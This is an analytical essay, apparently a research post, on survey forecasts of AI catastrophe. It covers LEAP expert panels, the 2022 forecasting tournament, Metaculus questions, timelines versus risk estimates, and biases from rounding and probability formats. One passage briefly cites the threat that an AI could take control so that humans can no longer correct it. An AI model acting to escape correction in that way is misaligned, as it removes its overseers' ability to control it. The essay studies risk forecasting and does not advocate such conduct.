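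The objection is stronger for robots than for software. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, programming tasks that take a person about three hours. It might well complete half of the eight-hour tasks, although freelance jobs tend to be messier than test problems. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it as the best match, so the options didn't exclude anyone's view. But offering a demanding scenario as the minimum may have led some respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would have.

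Neither criticism directly affects the risk forecasts in the table, because the institute told members to assume a given rate of progress and did not ask how likely it was. The second does affect how to read the 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 under slow progress, which assumes that AI keeps improving. Experts would presumably give a lower figure for a world in which it stops.

### Combining the scenarios

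Suppose, despite those doubts, that the 23% is a probability. A person's overall risk is the sum of the risk in each scenario multiplied by the chance of that scenario. Rapid progress contributes 0.23 × 10%, or 2.3 percentage points, to the risk by 2100. If the other scenarios each carry the slow scenario's 2% risk, they add 0.77 × 2%, or 1.5 points, and the total is about 3.8%. If they are as dangerous as rapid progress, the total is 10%.

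Accepting the experts' 2% risk under slow progress lowers the upper limit. Slow progress then contributes 0.28 × 2% to the overall risk, and only the risk under moderate progress is unknown. If that risk lies between the slow and rapid figures, the overall risk by 2100 is between 3.8% and 7.8%. The next table shows the same calculation for all three dates, beside the median forecasts that experts gave without assuming any scenario.

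| AI catastrophe by | Calculated range | Experts' direct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.29–0.74% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1.9–3.9% | 2% |
| 2100 | 3.8–7.8% | 5% |

The direct forecasts all fall within the calculated ranges, though those for 2030 and 2050 are near the bottom. The calculation reproduces them exactly if the risk under moderate progress is about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. Moderate progress would then be hardly more dangerous than slow progress until the middle of the century, and noticeably more dangerous after that. The experts may believe this, but the pattern could also come from people's preference for round numbers. A direct forecast of 2.5% for 2050 instead of 2% would nearly double the implied risk under moderate progress.

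The agreement also can't confirm the 23%. A lower chance of rapid progress would give the same total if moderate progress were somewhat riskier.

Strictly speaking, nobody should average medians like this at all. Take three people with these views:

| Person | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk otherwise | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 2% | 2.4% |
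| C | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |

The median chance of rapid progress is 20%, and the median risks are 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it. Combining these gives an overall risk of 3.6%, but the median overall risk is 2.4%. The figures differ because nobody in the group holds all three median views. LEAP's figures also mix a mean, the 23%, with medians, the risk forecasts. The experts' direct forecast of 5% is therefore a better summary of their views than any figure calculated from the scenarios.

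In this calculation, moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow to the rapid scenario adds 0.8 points to the overall risk by 2100. Some evidence supports a shift in that direction. LEAP's experts gave the 23% in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that they were substantially underestimating progress on a programming benchmark soon afterwards. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

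These results don't show that progress will reach the rapid scenario by 2030, because that scenario also requires robots that match the best human workers. Even someone who was certain of rapid progress and shared the experts' view of its dangers would put the risk by 2100 at 10%, only twice the experts' direct forecast.

### Smaller disasters, cybercrime and authoritarian rule

Experts and superforecasters thought an AI accident or attack on a much smaller scale was more likely than not. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

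The superforecasters gave the higher figure here, whereas in 2022 superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than experts did. These results are compatible, because someone can expect AI to cause serious accidents and still find it very hard to believe that one will kill a tenth of humanity. A catastrophe would kill over 800 million people, at least 16 million times the death toll required here. The median expert considers the smaller event about thirty times as likely as a catastrophe by 2050.

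Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. The experts' median forecasts therefore imply an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. In early 2025, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. The Metaculus question's financial threshold is a hundred times lower, which could explain much of the difference, but the experts and Metaculus users may also disagree about how soon AI will do serious harm.

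Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The first two causes could easily do $100 billion in damage without killing many people, so the forecasts cover economic damage as well as deaths.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough to restrict. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government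 action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI after its release.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as the step forecasters were asked about, because the models were already on the market, but it suggests that such a step was more likely than some had assumed.

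The survey also covered harms that would not count towards the catastrophe figures. A spread of authoritarian government, for example, might be a severe political disaster without changing the 10% death forecast. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The median expert expected about the same number in 2040, but gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

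The speed of AI progress affected the experts' forecasts of cybercrime losses less than their forecasts of catastrophe. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. The median expert expected reported losses to more than double to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to reach $70 billion if it is rapid. The rapid-progress forecast is about half again as high as the slow-progress one, compared with a fivefold difference for catastrophe by 2050 or 2100. Many respondents expected AI to make fraud easier through deepfakes and personalised messages.

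### Compared with the 2022 tournament

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament and the ninth LEAP survey were asked about the same outcome by the same three dates. The table gives median forecasts of an AI catastrophe, made without assuming anything about progress.

| AI catastrophe by | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
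| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5% |

The LEAP experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those of the tournament's AI experts, but more than double those of its superforecasters. For a catastrophe of any kind by 2100, the tournament's experts gave a 20% chance and its superforecasters gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's experts gave 10%.

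The experts' forecasts for 2030 look almost unchanged, but the 2026 forecast covers about four and a half years, while the earlier one covered about eight. Spread evenly over those periods, the forecast risk is about 0.07% a year, up from about 0.04%. Such small numbers from different groups are not enough to show that the risk rose, but they also don't support the idea that near-term danger has fallen.

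The most important difference is who took part. The tournament's figures come from about thirty AI specialists who were willing to spend months on the subject. LEAP's experts are a broader group, including economists and policy specialists. Ties to effective altruism also seem less common among them, at 28% compared with 42%, though the two projects measured those ties differently. One would expect the broader recruitment to produce a less concerned group.

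Tournament participants also debated their forecasts in teams, whereas LEAP members answer surveys on their own. This difference probably doesn't explain why LEAP's figures are lower, because the AI experts' median forecast of extinction fell by half during the tournament. Some of that fall may be due to experts dropping out. Without the debate, their catastrophe forecasts might have been even further above LEAP's.

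LEAP members also considered the scenarios in the same survey as the overall risk, which could have raised or lowered their forecasts. Imagining AI that outperforms everyone might make a catastrophe seem more likely, while forecasting the slow scenario might remind people that progress could fall short of expectations.

Later expected dates for powerful AI can't fully explain the gap. The median LEAP expert puts the risk by 2100 at 10% even when assuming that AI will match or surpass the best humans by the end of 2030. The tournament's AI experts put it at 12% without that assumption. Rapid progress should, if anything, make a catastrophe more likely, so LEAP's experts must consider very capable AI less dangerous than the tournament's AI experts did, either because the panel recruited less worried people or because opinion has changed since 2022.

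Superforecasters would offer a better comparison because both projects define the group by its record of accurate forecasts, though different participants and less debate could still explain some of the difference. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth survey gives only the experts' medians for catastrophe. It does give the superforecasters' median for the smaller harm event, 70%, but the 2022 tournament had no question with the same threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so this figure can't show whether superforecasters have become more worried.

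### Later surveys and forecasts by AI models

The panel's tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI and had no catastrophe question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall to 500,000 by 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress.

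Experts associated rapid AI progress with both a greater risk of catastrophe and much better health. This helps explain how a person can give a 10% chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions and still think AI will do more good than harm. But the median forecasts for life satisfaction hardly depended on how fast AI progressed. Forecasters noted that people's ratings of their own lives had stayed stable through a financial crisis and a pandemic, and some feared that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose.

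The institute has since published forecasts of the same catastrophe made by AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, the project whose figures Harford reported, takes the median forecast of four leading models. On 10 September 2026, the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. All three figures are higher than the human experts', and the last two are more than twice as high.

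The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the models worth consulting because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That benchmark can only test forecasts whose outcomes are already known, so it gives little evidence about accuracy over decades. The September figures also can't show whether human experts have become more worried since June, because the models might have given higher forecasts than the experts in June too.

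The models did agree with the experts that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. The institute had each model forecast the best score any AI would achieve six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. When it then asked the models to assume a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The experts' estimate for the same date was 12.5 times higher under rapid than under slow progress, but those scenarios differ far more than two plausible index scores six months ahead.

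## Why shorter timelines may leave a risk figure unchanged

Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) thirteen years earlier but left their median risk estimate at 5%. These answers can be consistent, because a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 combines the chance that very capable AI arrives by then with the chance that it causes a catastrophe once it arrives. Shorter timelines directly raise only the chance of arrival.

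Growiec and Prettner draw this distinction for extinction, separating the overall probability from the probability given transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work better than people. They report broad agreement that such systems account for most of the overall risk. If one ignores the danger from weaker AI and uses "AGI" loosely for the dangerous kind, the overall risk is a simple product:

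risk by 2100 = chance that AGI arrives by 2100 × chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it does

### How little earlier arrival can add

Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 4%. If new evidence raises the chance of arrival to 88%, the overall risk rises to 4.4%, and even certainty that AGI will arrive would raise it only to 5%. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest five percentage points would answer 5% in all three cases.

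The increase is small because this forecaster already expected AGI within the century. Moving its likely date from 2060 to 2047 mostly shifts probability between years that a question about risk by 2100 already covers. By contrast, someone who raises their probability of AGI this century from 20% to 80% should quadruple their risk estimate. Shorter timelines should therefore have raised risk estimates mainly among people who used to doubt that AGI would arrive at all.

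The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, as Karger told Rodriguez, and the concerned group gave it 88%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the final estimates of existential catastrophe at 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. Dividing each estimate by that group's chance of arrival gives a risk of about 0.13% and 23% if powerful AI arrives. A change in the sceptics' timelines alone could not have closed that gap, because raising their chance of arrival from 90% to 100% would have raised their overall estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

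AI Impacts' best-known questions are even less sensitive to arrival dates. The long-run question is already conditional on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existing. The general extinction question has no deadline, so extinction counts the same whether the AI arrives in 2047 or 2147.

Shorter AGI timelines should barely change the mean risk estimate, because the mean depends mostly on high answers, which can't rise much. A person who puts the overall risk at 90%, for example, must already give AGI at least a 90% chance of arriving.

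A question about catastrophe by the end of 2030 is a much better test. Suppose the same forecaster's extra eight percentage points all fall before that deadline, raising the chance of AGI by then from 2% to 10%. With a 5% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives, the chance of catastrophe by the deadline rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. That is a fivefold increase, whereas the same change in timelines raised the figure for 2100 by a tenth. The 5% may be too high, since AGI that arrives in late 2029 would have little time to do harm before the deadline, but halving it in both cases would still give a fivefold increase.

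Near-term questions test whether people have connected their timelines to their risk estimates. They can't show whose risk estimates are right, since reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely whether the risk was 0.1% or 0.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the 2022 tournament's 2030 questions to find out whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-run risk, but the results may not settle much. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, Morris (2023) notes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the tournament's short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the dangers those questions were meant to predict.

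### Less time to prepare

This section has so far assumed that the risk given AGI is 5% whenever AGI arrives, but many forecasters evidently think the date matters. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by then. If all the risk came from AGI and the date made no difference, the risk given AGI would be about 6%. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median risk of 10% if progress is rapid by 2030. The rapid scenario requires more than AGI, including very capable robots, so timing may explain only part of the difference.

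Earlier arrival of AGI can raise the total risk by 2100 because it adds years in which a catastrophe could happen. If AGI brought a constant 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, arrival in 2060 would give a total of 3.9% by 2100, and arrival in 2047 would give 5.2%. But if nearly all the danger came in the first few years after arrival, the total would be almost the same for both dates.

The tournament's follow-up survey suggests that its two groups disagreed about which of these is closer to the truth. Assuming AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster gave human extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two-thirds of the risk fell after 2100. The experts' medians were 6% and 7%. If AGI arrives earlier, more of a slow danger falls before 2100, so the superforecasters' 2100 figure should rise by a larger proportion than the experts'.

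The more common argument is that shorter timelines leave less time to prepare. Researchers need time to learn how to make powerful AI pursue the goals people intend, and governments need time to write rules and agree on them. Growiec and Prettner add that people may lose the ability to correct an AI once it has taken control, in which case the preparation must be finished before such a system exists. Extra years would help only if the technical problem were neither easy nor too hard for anyone to solve this century.

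Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) asks users to estimate the existential risk from AGI for each of several arrival dates. Existential risk usually means more than extinction, and Growiec and Prettner's definition includes futures in which survivors are permanently stuck in a drastically worse state. The table shows Metaculus' figures from November 2025 beside two invented timelines, each a set of probabilities for when AGI arrives. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 in the longer timeline and by 2047 in the shorter one, the same dates as in the researcher surveys.

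| AGI arrives | Existential risk if it does | Chance of arrival, longer timeline | Chance of arrival, shorter timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 18% | 30% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% | 30% | 25% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% | 30% | 23% |
| By 2100, total | – | 80% | 88% |

Multiplying the risk for each period by the chance that AGI arrives then, and adding the results, gives an overall risk of 15.3% for the longer timeline and 20.9% for the shorter one. The increase is more than a third, compared with a tenth when the conditional risk was constant. The shorter timeline adds about 7.4 points from the two periods before 2040 and removes about 1.9 from the two later periods, which become less likely. Bringing AGI forward from 2070 to 2050 would add almost nothing, because the risk hardly differs between the two later periods.

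The levels in the second column are hard to believe alongside Metaculus' other figures. In October 2025, users answering will_aldred's question gave a 2% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The narrower outcome and the five-year limit explain some of the difference, but different people also answered. Metaculus won't resolve the arrival-date question until 2125, so forecasters have little scoring incentive to be careful. 50% is also a natural answer for someone who doesn't know, and Metaculus showed the same 50% for arrival before 2025, a period that had already passed.

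The downward slope is more plausible than the levels, but it doesn't measure how much delay would reduce the risk. If AGI arrives by 2029, that would also mean it was easier to build than many people thought, and perhaps that several rival groups can build it. Those conditions could be dangerous however much time people had to prepare.

If most respondents accepted the argument about preparation, both the median and the mean would rise. If only respondents who were already worried accepted it, the mean would rise but the median would not change.

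### Reasons for the conditional risk to fall

The events that shortened timelines also gave people reasons for optimism. After OpenAI released GPT-4, three of the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration lowered their risk estimates because governments and the public had begun to pay attention. A small fall in conditional risk can offset the effect of earlier arrival. In the example with 80% and 88%, the overall risk stays at 4% if the conditional risk falls from 5% to 4.55%. With the Metaculus figures, the conditional risks would all have to fall by about a quarter.

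Some of LEAP's forecasters expected accidents to lead to protective rules in time. Those who thought a government would soon restrict an AI release also pointed to Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, whose powers were due to take effect in August 2026. Optimists in the 2022 tournament had argued that regulation would follow once AI became dangerous, and that developers would build in fail-safes or use some AI systems to check others. They also thought forecasters tend to underestimate defences that don't exist yet.

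Some of their teammates replied that safety research was falling behind. They cited a forecasting contest in which participants underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

Accidents may lead to protective measures, but they also show that AI is dangerous. It isn't clear which effect the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration expected to be stronger. When they imagined two escalating AI disasters, their median risk estimate was above their overall 20% in the ten-minute version of the question and below it in the one-hour version.

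Experience with deployed models should also lower the conditional risk if the lessons carry over to more capable systems, because developers can study real failures while most are still survivable. Growiec and Prettner doubt that the lessons will carry over. They argue that training on human feedback, the usual way to correct today's language models, won't work for transformative AI. If they are right, years of good behavior from chatbots could lead people to lower their risk estimates too far.

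Reassurance of this kind should lower the mean more than the median, since very worried people can lower their estimates the most. The researchers' answers on "extremely bad" outcomes fit that pattern, since only the mean fell between 2022 and 2023. Their answers on extinction don't fit it, because those means hardly changed.

### Round numbers and changing samples

Rounding can hide a change in the median even when every respondent has become more worried. Suppose each researcher's private estimate rises by a tenth. A person who writes 5% for anything between 2.5% and 7.5% will switch to 10% only if their estimate was above about 6.8%. If the estimates are spread evenly over that range, about one in seven will switch.

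In 2023, 47% of researchers answered the general extinction question with 10% or more. If another 20% had answered 5% and a few of them then switched to 10%, the share at 10% or more could rise to just under half while the median stayed at 5%. If slightly more of them switched, the median would double to 10%.

The mean is a better guide here, because rounding up and rounding down largely cancel out. A rise of a tenth would take the mean from 16.2% to about 17.8%. But the comparison between 2022 and 2023 had a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so the survey couldn't have detected such a rise either.

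Familiar numbers may also keep a median from changing. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. A participant with no firm opinion might reasonably have started from that figure. The experts' final median for extinction was 3%, so they didn't simply copy the number, but nobody knows what they would have answered without the list.

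A change in who answers a survey can easily outweigh any effect of timelines. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The audience's mean estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, more than three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Kestin and Soares say the gap likely comes from differences in sample, wording, answer ranges and date. Their question also assumed "unimpeded" AI development, which rules out much of the regulation that might lower the conditional risk.

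Much smaller differences in recruitment also matter, especially for means. If the organisers replace ten people in a group of 100 who answer 1% with ten who answer 60%, the mean rises by 5.9 points. The median may not change if enough people in the middle answer 5%.

Asking the same people twice removes this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for LEAP's forecasts of AI's overall impact, and the ninth survey could provide the first set of answers for a similar comparison on catastrophe.

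### One chance in thirty million

Another result in the 2022 tournament report raises doubts about the percentages themselves. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then asked people to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

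The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so its results can't show which change had the effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". Someone expressing the same mild worry might therefore choose a smaller probability in the one-in-X format, but is unlikely to choose one hundreds of thousands of times smaller. The examples probably had a larger effect. Both medians are slightly below the 1 in 10 million given for a future president, as if people had looked for the rarest event mentioned and gone a little lower. Giving the same examples as percentages, or using the one-in-X format with only common events, would help separate the two explanations.

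In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee writing in a personal capacity said the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who already had opinions, and superforecasters, who are used to using probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still have cut the AI figure by a factor of 600.

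Grace doubts that the researchers' 5% stands for a much smaller probability. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she points out that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. If 5% stood for something tiny, then 10% and 50% presumably would too, or the true answers would have an odd gap between the tiny values and the large ones. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI should have learned to use smaller numbers, yet they give somewhat higher ones.

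She accepts that many answers of 0% or 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean. For example, if a fifth of respondents wrote 1% but meant practically zero, the mean would be too high by 0.2 percentage points.

Her argument about whole numbers works for people who have a definite tiny probability in mind. The college graduates may not have had any number in mind until the question suggested a range. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other, the kind of change she finds hard to imagine. Her point about researchers who have thought more is stronger, though they may have thought about it because they were worried. She is also right that the experiment has apparently been done only once, and that nobody has shown the one-in-X answers to be more accurate.

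If researchers had answered in the one-in-X format, the median might have been far lower, while the mean could have stayed high. If one person in ten still gave a 50% chance, the mean would be at least 5% whatever everyone else answered. AI Impacts has used percentages in every round, so the format can't have created a change between rounds, but it could have hidden one if many researchers write 5% to mean "unlikely" and would still write it after becoming somewhat more worried.

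This is a problem for near-term questions, which should respond most to shorter timelines but also involve the smallest probabilities. Morris notes that people often treat a tiny chance as zero, then exaggerate it once someone asks them to think about it. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known, and to ask them whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the risk of being struck by lightning. Such comparisons could bring back the problem with the examples by giving people a particular rare event to imitate. A reader of the plan suggested first asking for a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it, which would avoid this.
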